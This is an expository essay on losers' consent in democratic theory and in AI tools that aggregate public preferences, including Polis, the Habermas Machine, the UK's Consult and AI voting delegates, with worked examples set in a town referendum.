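# Losers' consent in majority rule and in AI systems that turn public preferences into policy

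## What it means for losers to consent

Losers' consent is the acceptance of a collective decision by those who wanted a different one. Political scientists use the term mostly for elections, because a democracy lasts only if people who backed the losing side let the winner govern. When they don't, the results can be violent. *Losing the vote, losing the faith*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, gives the example of Jair Bolsonaro's supporters, who invaded government buildings in Brasília after he lost the Brazilian presidency. But the idea applies to any method of making a group decision, including AI systems that gather citizens' preferences and combine them into a policy, since these also leave some people with a result they opposed.

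Suppose a town of 10,000 voters holds a referendum on closing its main street to cars. Under majority rule, the option with more than half of the votes binds everyone, including those who voted against it. Six thousand people vote to close the street and 4,000 vote to keep it open. The barriers go up, and nearly all of the 4,000 drive the long way round. Why do they comply, when they still think the closure is a mistake and the town's few police officers could not hold back 4,000 determined people?

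People who lose a vote on restricting traffic on a street may obey the result for different reasons. Some fear a fine, some think a fair vote settles the matter, and some rarely used the street anyway. The effect on traffic is the same, but it would be odd to call all of these motives consent.

### Complying, approving and owing

The word "consent" covers at least three different things. People comply when they do what a decision requires. They may also have a favourable attitude to the decision or to the system that produced it. And they may have a moral obligation, regardless of how they act or feel. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes losers' consent as accepting an election result, recognising the government's right to carry out its policies, and abiding by those policies. This description includes both attitudes and conduct,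 but leaves open whether the government actually has that right.

A driver who thinks the referendum was a farce may still comply, staying off the main street because of the camera. The Loop excludes this driver by defining losers' consent as a willingness to accept the result voluntarily. Survey evidence suggests that such reluctant acquiescence is common. For *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026) showed 5,370 German adults five invented election results each in March 2024. Respondents rated how acceptable each result was from 0 to 10, and those who gave a rating below 5 also rated how likely they were to join a protest against it. They rated 55% of the results below the midpoint but leaned towards protesting against only 23%, so in more than half of the cases where people rejected a result, they did not expect to protest. The 55%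 probably overstates how often Germans would reject a real result, because a computer assembled the governing coalitions at random and some combined parties that are far apart politically. Both ratings are also only predictions of how respondents would react to a real loss.

Conversely, a resident may think the referendum was fair and defend it to the neighbours, but still slip past the barrier at six in the morning. People who support speed limits but drive too fast are in the same position.

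Having an obligation to obey a law is different from obeying it or approving of how it was made. Philosophers use "political obligation" for a moral duty to obey the law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) distinguishes this from legal obligation, which is only a fact about what the law requires. Under a tyranny, people have a legal obligation to pay their taxes, and most of them may pay, but the tyrant's law may not itself give them a moral duty to do so. Philosophical anarchists deny that even the citizens of a reasonably just state have a general duty to obey its laws. A philosophical anarchist living in the town could approve of the referendum and respect the barriers, and still maintain that nobody has a moral duty to obey the town.

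Most theorists who believe in political obligation think it is content-independent, meaning that people have a reason to do what the law requires because the law requires it, whatever they think of its merits. Losers need this kind of reason. The 4,000 think closing the main street was a bad idea, so they would see no reason to stay off it if the only reason were that closing it was a good idea. Other moral reasons can still outweigh the duty to obey, as they would for someone driving an injured child to hospital.

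The first philosophical discussion of the problem is Plato's *Crito*. In 399 BCE an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death, and his friends arranged an escape. In Plato's account, Socrates refused to go. He argued that escaping would break his agreements with the city, and he doubted that a city could survive if private individuals set aside the verdicts of its courts. Socrates complied with the verdict and believed he was obliged to, but philosophers disagree about whether he was.

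Philosophers use "consent" differently from political scientists. For John Locke, consent creates the obligation to obey, and a person can give it tacitly by living in a country. David Hume replied that this is like saying that a man whom sailors carried aboard in his sleep has agreed to obey the captain, because he is free to jump into the sea. Losers' consent, the political scientists' term, is a response to a particular decision after it has been made. If Hume is right, residents who stay in the town after the referendum have not agreed to anything by staying.

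### Legitimacy as a belief and as a right

Two meanings of "legitimacy" correspond to this split between what people think and what they owe. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker deserves obedience. A decision or decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has a right to obedience, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the first meaning to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief in it. For the second, it describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an effective authority claims the right to rule and gets enough people to go along, while a legitimate authority actually has that right.

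Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. Suppose the town clerk announces that closing the street won by 6,000 votes to 4,000 when it actually lost, and nobody ever finds out. The opponents accept the result in good faith. The decision has perceived legitimacy, but it lacks normative legitimacy on any view that ties the town's right to decide to the votes people actually cast. Now suppose the clerk counted honestly, but a false rumour of fraud persuades the 4,000 opponents that they were cheated. The town may have every right to close the street, but the decision lacks perceived legitimacy among those 4,000 people.

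Some theorists doubt that the line is this sharp. David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. Even on his account, a poll showing that losers accept a decision would not prove the decision legitimate, because losers can accept something that is wrong by their own standards, as they do in the case of the lying clerk. John Rawls thought that legitimacy requires less than justice, so institutions could be unjust and still legitimate. On this view, a shopkeeper on the main street can call the closure unjust and still grant that the town had the right to make it.

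Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, model legitimacy as a sense of obligation to obey that leads to compliance. This sense of obligation is a belief, so it can be mistaken. An authority could strengthen it with better publicity, without changing how it decides.

Procedural fairness, which is how fairly a decision was reached, as distinct from what was decided, might produce such a belief in people who lost. *Accepting the Election Outcome* (Nadeau and Blais, 1993), an early article on losers' consent, borrows the political scientist Stephen Weatherford's description of a fair system as one that resolves issues in a regular, predictable way and gives everyone open and equal access to the decision. The rival explanation is outcome favourability, which is how far a decision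 matches what a person wanted. The 6,000 who wanted the street closed got a favourable outcome, so their contentment is little evidence of how fair the referendum was as a procedure. If the 4,000 who lost accept the closure, something other than a favourable outcome must explain it. Researchers dispute how much a fair procedure can increase acceptance. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) argues that outcome favourability is the dominant influence on whether people accept policy decisions.

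### How researchers measure it

*Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug, gave the modern study of the subject its name and much of its agenda. It seeks to explain how people respond when their side loses an election, and how political institutions make losing easier or harder to bear. A project summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also titled *Losers' Consent*, describes a central part of the work, which compared 18 older democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. Losers supported the political system less than winners did on every measure. Anderson and his colleagues also proposed that losing does more damage in new democracies because people there have not yet learned to lose. The former ruling Communist parties were an extreme case, since the old system had guaranteed them victory. Their voters supported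 democracy less than other voters did but had at least as much confidence in parliament, perhaps because some of these parties could continue their fight there.

The standard measure in this research is the winner-loser gap, the difference between winners and losers in satisfaction with democracy or in acceptance of a decision. Tomic and colleagues calculated it using surveys from 35 elections in 30 countries, which asked people which party they voted for and how satisfied they were with the way democracy works in their country, on a scale from 1 to 5. In presidential systems, the researchers counted people who voted for the elected president's party as winners. In parliamentary systems, they counted people whose party joined the government, so someone who voted for the largest party was a loser if smaller parties formed a coalition without it. The gap is the winners' average satisfaction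 minus the losers', after statistical adjustment for differences such as age and education. It was 0.33 points, but fell to 0.19 when the researchers also adjusted for the size of each voter's party, so part of the apparent effect of losing is the effect of supporting a small party.

Satisfaction with democracy is only an indirect measure of consent, and people's answers also reflect their views of the economy and the government's performance. Tomic and colleagues criticise studies that treat the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers as evidence of missing consent, pointing out that some disappointment among losers is unavoidable. The gap can also shrink because winners grow less satisfied, even if losers' satisfaction doesn't change.

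A more direct method is to ask losers whether they accept the result. After the Canadian election of 1988, which was mainly about a free trade agreement with the United States, Nadeau and Blais used a survey question on whether the result gave the winning Conservatives the right to implement the agreement. Among losers, 58% said yes, compared with 93% of winners. In *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan surveyed 1,514 people in the United Kingdom days after the Brexit referendum of June 2016, in which 51.9% of voters chose to leave the European Union. They asked whether the government should accept the result, or reject it and hold a second referendum. Of those who had supported remaining, 37% said the government should accept it.

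The Brexit survey also asked about satisfaction with democracy. Among the losers who accepted the result, whom the researchers call "graceful", 57% were satisfied with British democracy, slightly more than among the winners. Among the "sore" losers, who rejected it, 37% were satisfied. Satisfaction and consent are therefore related, but inferring consent from satisfaction would misclassify the 43% of graceful losers who did not report being satisfied and the 37% of sore losers who did. Asking directly about acceptance can also mislead, because the referendum did not legally bind the government and a few respondents may have rejected the result for that reason rather than because they lost.

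### Advice and decisions

An aggregation system is any procedure, with or without AI, that turns many people's input into one result. Examples include a ballot count and a language model that condenses thousands of public comments into one recommendation. Some of these systems advise officials, who then decide, while in others the output is the decision. That legal difference matters for what losers are supposed to accept.

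A citizens' assembly in Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal with about 250,000 people, was advisory. Over a weekend in June 2023, around a hundred residents heard experts, discussed four reforms to local elections and voted on each. They rejected compulsory voting by 62 votes to 35. Blais, Daoust and colleagues (2025), in *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, found that at least two-thirds of the losers on each vote were very satisfied with how the assembly had gone. But the organisers had told everyone that the assembly had no mandate, and the government of Quebec held the power to change the election rules, so the losers had to accept only that most participants disagreed with them. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a binding defeat. It may also reflect the free lunches, a possibility the researchers raise.

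The legal form of a vote does not always show whether it is a decision or only advice. The Brexit referendum was advisory in law, but the government had sent every household a leaflet promising to implement the result. When more than 4.1 million people signed a petition for a second referendum, with higher thresholds for turnout and majority, the government replied that the decision "must be respected". Losers had good reason to treat the vote as the decision. Officials' willingness to depart from the output is a better guide than the legal label. If a town council adopts every recommendation of an AI system without examining it, the system is deciding, even if the council's rules call it an adviser.

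Under majority rule, the 4,000 drivers have four possible reasons besides the fine to accept the closure. They could win later, because another referendum can reopen the street. They had an equal say, because every vote counted the same. They can check the result by watching the count or demanding a recount. And a mayor or council answers for the decision, whom they can question, challenge and vote out. An AI system that gathers and combines preferences might preserve or remove any of these reasons.

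## How AI systems turn public input into a decision, and who loses

A driver who lost the referendum on the main street knows what the question was, how they voted, and that more people voted the other way. An AI system that gathers and combines preferences usually has more steps. Someone decides whom to ask and what to ask them. Staff or software record the answers, a procedure combines them into a ranking or a text, and an official acts on the result or sets it aside. People can lose at any of these steps, often without anyone outvoting them. For example, if the software files a resident's objection under the wrong heading, the resident will probably never find out.

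### Before the counting starts

People can lose because the organisers don't ask them. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Global Assembly, an international citizens' assembly, where a selection algorithm left out people from the Pacific Island states on grounds of fairness. Climate change affects those states more than almost anywhere else. An even-handed lottery can easily have this effect. If everyone on Earth had the same chance of getting one of 100 seats, a country of 100,000 people would get a seat about once in 800 draws. That is fair to each individual, but it usually leaves the country with no member in the assembly, and its citizens may not know that there was a draw.

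The choice of question can also create losers. For experiments with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements on behalf of groups, a language model drafted the questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this lets the AI system set the political agenda. In the town, a consultation that asks "How should we make the main street safer for pedestrians?" has already gone against residents who think the street is fine. This kind of loss is easier to notice than most, because those residents can see the wording and complain about it.

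Recording the answers is harder to observe from outside. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, argues that institutions have their own ways of writing, and that officials may disregard contributions from people who don't know the conventions. Language models could help by turning a personal story into the kind of argument officials expect, but they could also make the problem worse. Computer Weekly quotes a warning from an evaluation of the UK Department for Transport's consultation tool that a language model "may perform worse on responses that are written in poor English" or that contain slang. This is a warning, not a measured error rate, but if it's right, the people who lose at this step are those who already find it hardest to complain.

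### Opinion mapping: Polis

Polis is an open-source web application for finding out where a large group agrees and disagrees. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. An organiser sets a topic, participants write short statements about it, and other participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each one. Nobody can reply to a statement. The calculations use only the votes, so the software needs no language model and works equally well in Chinese or English.

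The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It drops participants who voted on fewer than seven statements. Most of the others will not have seen every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which participants' votes differ most. It uses the top two directions to draw a map on which people with similar voting records appear close together.

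Filling the gaps with averages would pull people who cast few votes towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. A clustering method called K-means then groups people who are near each other on the map. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one that makes the groups most compact and distinct.

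Polis can then rank statements by what its developers call group-informed consensus. For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with the statement, and it multiplies these estimates together:

score = product, over all groups, of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

*Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives the same formula. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when a group has not voted yet. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does.

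Suppose 100 residents of the town use Polis, and the software finds a group of 80 people and a group of 20. Everyone votes on three statements about the main street.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 72 | 2 | 74 | 0.12 |
| Close it on Sundays only | 48 | 14 | 62 | 0.41 |
| Leave it as it is | 8 | 18 | 26 | 0.09 |

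Full closure scores (73/82) × (3/22), or about 0.12. Sunday closure scores (49/82) × (15/22), or about 0.41, although 12 fewer people support it. The result depends heavily on which group a supporter belongs to. If the remaining eight people in the large group also supported full closure, its score would rise only from 0.12 to 0.13. If eight more people in the small group supported it instead, its score would rise to 0.45, higher than Sunday closure's.

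This gives a small, united group something close to a veto. When all 20 members oppose a statement, its score cannot exceed 0.045, even if the other 80 all support it. A statement that only half of each group supports scores 0.25. The Computational Democracy Project says it intends this effect as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. A persistent minority, which loses on nearly every issue under majority rule, has good reason to welcome it.

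People who want change are at a disadvantage. "Leave it as it is" has the lowest score in the table because the large group dislikes it, but the street stays open to cars unless the council acts. If nobody had thought of Sunday closure, and the council acted only on statements with broad support across both groups, the street would stay as it is, with 26 people in favor and 74 against. In the referendum, 4,000 people lost to 6,000 and could see why. Here the majority would lose because keeping the street open to cars is the default, and the council could truthfully say that closing it lacked broad support across both groups.

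Whether a minority gets this protection depends on how the software groups people. Suppose it had divided the same 100 residents into two groups of 50, with the supporters of each statement spread evenly between them. Full closure would then score 0.53 and Sunday closure 0.38, so full closure would win instead, though nobody had changed their vote. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the grouping. A minority that differs from everyone else on one important matter, but votes like its neighbours on the rest, may not show up as a group, and then it has no veto.

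A 2015 discussion about Uber in vTaiwan, a process in which the public in Taiwan helps draft regulations, illustrates this. The map separated supporters of Uber from its opponents, and its two directions captured about 28% of the variation in people's votes. The other 72% did not affect the grouping. Close to 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 200 statements, but the analysis covered only 1,238 people and 98 statements. Moderators removed statements they considered unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software removed people with fewer than seven votes. Small and colleagues admit that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on moderators' goodwill.

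In vTaiwan's online discussion of Uber, supporters and opponents agreed that safety came first, that drivers should have liability insurance and that the rules should be fair. This agreement was useful to officials who had to write regulations, but the groups still disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer and whether Uber already had enough regulation. Somebody had to lose on these points, and the consensus score could not determine who. Face-to-face discussions and then lawmaking followed the online stage.

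The losers may not find out how many people shared their view. Polis can show participants the map and how each group voted, so a supporter of full closure could discover that 74 people agreed with them. But organisers can switch the display off, and a resident who saw only the ranking might well conclude that most people preferred Sunday closure. The Computational Democracy Project's own guide to Polis lists "the danger of engineering false consensus" among its topics.

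Connor (2026) goes further in *Computing consensus* and argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". She cites a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial. Its leader could find no substantive connection between the statements Polis had identified as consensus. Polis counts votes without reading the text, so the highest-scoring statements may be about insurance, bus lanes and street lighting, and need not add up to a policy. Connor's evidence is mostly press coverage and the developers' public remarks, so it gives little indication of how often participants feel misled.

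### Statement writing: the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine writes a paragraph that a group can endorse. DeepMind's researchers named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free and rational discussion can lead to agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports tests of the system on British adults, usually in groups of five.

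Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses the opinions to draft many candidate statements, for example 32. Another model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots. Participants rank a shortlist of statements, and their actual rankings decide the winner. Each participant writes a critique of the winning statement, the system produces revised statements in the same way, and participants rank again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

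The designers count the ballots with the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. If no draft does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The method is a form of majority rule, so if the same three people in a group of five prefer one draft to all the others, that draft wins whatever the other two think. Any protection for those two has to come from the drafts or from the round of critique.

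To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison did not include a round of critique for either side. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

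In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They may have preferred it only because they had just worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the participants' critiques. Participants ranked the revisions that used the critiques above those that ignored them.

To see how dissenters fared, the researchers converted each text into numbers and measured where it fell on a line between agreement and disagreement with the proposal. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36, so objecting got the minority more than its share. But this measures only the text's position on that line, and a paragraph can move towards the dissenters by acknowledging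 their concerns at length while still recommending what the majority wanted. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the human ones did, but found no difference between the two in whether they included the minority's view.

Opinions also shifted. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Agreement within groups (the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other) rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. Merely reading one another's opinions had no such effect. A dissenter who is persuaded by the discussion is no longer a loser and needs no reason to consent. But participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, so most people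 were not persuaded.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually provide. Endorsement was as high as in the earlier groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

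None of these statements became policy, so people could endorse one without having to live with a resulting decision. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their unresolved argument, and call this "settled disagreement". Endorsing such a statement is quite different from accepting a decision. A shopkeeper could endorse a balanced paragraph about the main street and still be furious when the barriers go up.

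Participants can tell whether they dislike the winning statement, but they don't see the drafts that the simulated election rejected or the rankings that the model predicted for them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers these rankings instead of asking people for them. If the model predicts someone's ranking wrongly, the draft they would have liked best may never reach the shortlist, and they can't object because they never saw it. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), several of the system's designers worry that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They propose letting participants see and correct the predictions.

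The designers also worry that maximising endorsement in a group of thousands could lead to short, bland statements, and that nobody can easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions is faithful. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages that participants can inspect. They have not yet shown that this works.

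A vague group statement lets whoever carries it out decide who loses. Everybody in a town may endorse "The main street should be safe and welcoming", and nobody loses until an official decides what this means for cars. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement on a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. Two language models rated how readily a policymaker could act on each result, using a five-point scale. The platform's own voting method scored 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other, while a single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether being specific reduced support. One judge rated the specific statement as representing users better than a plain summary only 26% of the time, and the other did so 87% of the time. The test covered just ten deliberations, so the size of the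 trade-off remains uncertain.

Other critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine rather than its accuracy. Palomo Hernández argues that it gives agreement too much weight and reduces citizens to writing and rating opinions without ever meeting. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and regarded some consensus as a precondition for discussion. In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter responding to the *Science* article, Spang and Coeckelbergh object that the simulated election gives every participant's ranking equal weight. A shopkeeper who might go bankrupt therefore counts for as much as a resident who drives down the street twice a year. Ordinary referendums also weight everyone equally, so the objection applies to them too.

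### Summaries of consultations: Consult

When a government asks for written comments on a proposal, it invites arguments as well as preferences, and it doesn't promise to do what most people want. The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year, and according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025), officials estimate that analysing the replies takes 75,000 days of work. The government has its own tool, Consult, to speed this up.

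A language model reads the answers to each question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit and approve the list, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Officials see charts of how often each theme came up and can search the underlying answers.

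Unlike Polis and the Habermas Machine, Consult has no rule for picking a winner. It counts themes, and an official or minister decides what to do about them. They can favor a theme that appears in 40 answers over one that appears in 900, and may have good reason to, since a single letter about a legal mistake can matter more than hundreds of copies of a campaign email.

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Consult Evaluation* that the tool was generally good at matching answers to themes. Staff also reviewed all of the roughly 2,000 responses. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government's page about the tool, reports that reviewers changed nothing in 60% of responses and that Consult had an F1 score of 0.76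 out of 1. An F1 score combines the share of the tool's labels that reviewers agreed with and the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. The differences between the tool's labels and the reviewers' labels had a negligible effect on which themes were most common.

This is good evidence that Consult can identify what many people say, but much weaker evidence that it can identify rare arguments. Suppose a resident writes that closing the main street would stop her from dropping her disabled mother at the pharmacy door, and the tool files this under "parking". Among 2,000 responses, one misfiled letter won't change the order of the themes. But if hers was the only letter to make the point, and no official reads it, the council will decide without knowing about it. The 60% figure may also slightly overstate the tool's accuracy, because reviewers who start from an existing label may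 let a doubtful one pass.

People who lose in this way have little chance of finding out. When a council closes the street despite the letter about the pharmacy, the writer can't tell whether officials weighed her argument and rejected it or never saw it. She might accept a considered rejection as a fair defeat, but an overlooked argument is a mistake that somebody ought to correct. Consult didn't create this uncertainty, which also existed when tired officials read thousands of letters by hand. But human mistakes vary from reader to reader, while a model may mishandle the same kind of letter every time. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that language-model summaries often under-represent minority views.

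### Predicted preferences: models that vote for absent people

A predicted preference is a model's estimate of how a person would vote, used alongside an actual vote or in place of one. The Habermas Machine uses such predictions to decide which drafts people see, and the people then vote. Some researchers have explored letting a model vote on behalf of people who don't turn up.

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI Voting*, simulated more than 50,000 voters with language models. They gave the models a description of a real person, including demographic details and political views, asked them to fill in a ballot, and compared it with that person's choices. In US national elections with two options, the models matched people 82.3% of the time. They did far worse on participatory budgeting, in which residents choose from a long list of local projects for the city to fund.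 In a budgeting vote in Aarau, Switzerland, they matched 27.15% of the choices on a survey that voters filled in beforehand and only 5.2% on the actual ballots.

A model that predicts 82.3% of votes correctly could still get the result wrong. Suppose 3,000 of the town's 10,000 voters take part in the referendum and the model votes on behalf of the other 7,000. About 1,240 of its ballots would be wrong. If the errors fell evenly on both sides, they would mostly cancel out. But each wrong ballot takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so if all the errors favoured closure, they would shift the margin by almost 2,500 votes, which is more than the original margin of 2,000.

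Group results were often better than individual ones. When the researchers combined the budgeting ballots using rules that give each group of voters its share of the money, the winning projects matched the real ones by 68.8% on average, well above the match under the usual method of funding the most popular projects first. In one test of low turnout, the researchers simulated 126 of 252 voters staying home and had models vote on behalf of up to 94 of them. This brought the outcome closer to the full-turnout result, and the models helped more when the absent voters had little interest in politics than when the researchers picked them at random.

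The study used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, which are very old models by the standards of 2026, and a conventional statistical model did slightly better than any of them. The researchers needed real choices to compare with the predictions, so they treated some people who had given their views as absent voters. People who never vote may be harder to predict, though this is difficult to check.

Low and colleagues cite Jarrett and others, who define a digital representative as faithful if it leads to the same collective outcome as the person would have. By this standard, a model could get most individual budgeting ballots wrong and still count as faithful, as long as the same projects won. But a voter who wanted a playground might reasonably object if the model cast their ballot for a car park, even if the playground had no chance of winning.

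Habermolt, a platform that Low and colleagues run, uses delegation with newer models and real users. An AI agent interviews each user and stores notes about their views. The agent can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for the user and rank other agents' proposals. The Schulze method picks a winner from the rankings. Users need not be present or even know that a discussion is happening. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

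Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for the first group and 0.649 for the second, where 1 means identical in direction. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default position on the topic may be replacing the information the agent has about its user. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic and people who agree to such an interview may hold more varied views.

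Users can correct their agents at any time, and Habermolt emails them something to review every week. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Perhaps the rest were satisfied, but many may not have looked. A correction also applies only to future discussions unless the user finds and edits each earlier opinion. People can therefore lose on Habermolt because their own vote counted against them without their knowing it was cast, which can't happen in a referendum.

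### What governments use in late 2026

Governments have adopted the systems that map or summarise opinions. Taiwan is the best-known user of Polis. Its vTaiwan process covered Uber, Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. Small and colleagues reported in 2021 that Polis had become part of Join, a government participation platform. Connor notes that other national and municipal governments have also used Polis.

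In the UK, Consult took about two hours to group by theme more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Consult was not yet available to every department in July 2026, when the government's registration page, *Consult* (2026), had a waiting list and gave 2027 as the planned date for a full rollout. The Department for Transport built a separate tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The department holds around 55 consultations a year, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation*. English planning authorities have also tried PlanAI on comments about local plans, the documents that set out where building can take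 place. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) quotes a participant who found it powerful but "not a replacement for officer expertise".

The Habermas Machine is still a research system, and its designers' 2026 essay is partly about what using it in public decisions would require. Models that vote for absent citizens exist in simulations and on voluntary platforms such as Habermolt. Enríquez and colleagues want to limit them to such settings, and argue that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions.

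In all of these government uses, the output is advice. Taiwanese officials and legislators still write the rules after a Polis discussion, and British ministers and councils decide what to do about the themes their software finds. In law, then, a resident who loses has lost to a person or a public body. How much this matters in practice depends on whether officials read the responses as well as the summary. After the Scottish test, the government said it would start using Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Officials can still open and search the responses, but one who reads only the charts will decide based on what the software included, and a resident whose argument it missed will have lost before the official decides.

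## The chance of winning later

Opponents of the street closure may put up with it because they expect another chance. A future council could hold a second referendum, or they could win the next vote on a different issue. The political scientist Adam Przeworski built an account of democracy on this expectation. In his account, losers comply if they find that complying serves them better than resisting, even if they don't believe that the winners deserved to win or that losers have a duty to obey.

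### Why accepting defeat can pay

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski (1999) imagines that a coin toss, not necessarily a fair one, chooses the government. The winners take office and, within constitutional limits, the larger share of whatever there is to divide, and the losers get the rest. When their term ends, the winners have to toss the coin again. This government has no electoral reason to please anyone, since its conduct doesn't affect the next toss.

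Both sides may still prefer tossing a coin to fighting. The losers would do better in the short run by rebelling, but they do better overall by waiting if they have a good enough chance of winning a later toss. The winners would gain by refusing to toss again, but that might provoke a revolt. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because each side does best by keeping to the rules as long as the other side does.

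A simplified version of the losers' calculation uses five numbers. Winning a round is worth w and losing it is worth l. The losers' chance of winning any later round is p. The discount factor, d, is the value of a round relative to the one before it, and F is the value of resisting now. If the rounds continue indefinitely, losers comply when

l + [d/(1 − d)] × [pw + (1 − p)l] ≥ F

The first l is what they get from the round they just lost. The second bracket is what they can expect on average from each later round. Multiplying it by d/(1 − d) gives the total for all later rounds, with each round discounted more heavily than the last.

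Suppose w = 10, l = 2, d = 0.9 and F = 35, so that d/(1 − d) is 9. Losers with a 40% chance of winning each later round can expect 5.2 per round. Complying is worth 2 + 9 × 5.2 = 48.8, which is more than 35, so they comply. For losers with no chance of ever winning, complying is worth only 2 + 9 × 2 = 20, so they resist. The break-even chance is about 21%, so these losers would comply even if they expected to lose almost four in five later rounds.

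Losers also have to care about the future and believe that it will include more votes. If d falls to 0.8, complying is worth only 22.8, even with a 40% chance of winning. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes how a democracy can break down when this belief weakens. When one party tries to overturn an election, the other may conclude that it will never win again if its opponents return to power. That makes it less willing to keep to the rules, which gives its opponents more to fear.

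The formula is useful for comparing remedies, even though the numbers are invented and nobody could measure F for the town's drivers. If l rises from 2 to 5, people who never win get 5 + 9 × 5 = 50, and complying is again the better choice for them. Protecting losers can therefore replace giving them a turn at winning. The council might let opponents of the closure use the street for deliveries, or give them free parking nearby. *When Should the Majority Rule?* describes national protections, including the US Bill of Rights for individuals, federalism to shield local majorities from the national one, and quotas for ethnic or religious minorities in parliament or cabinet. It also points out that some of these institutions protect minorities that already have considerable power.

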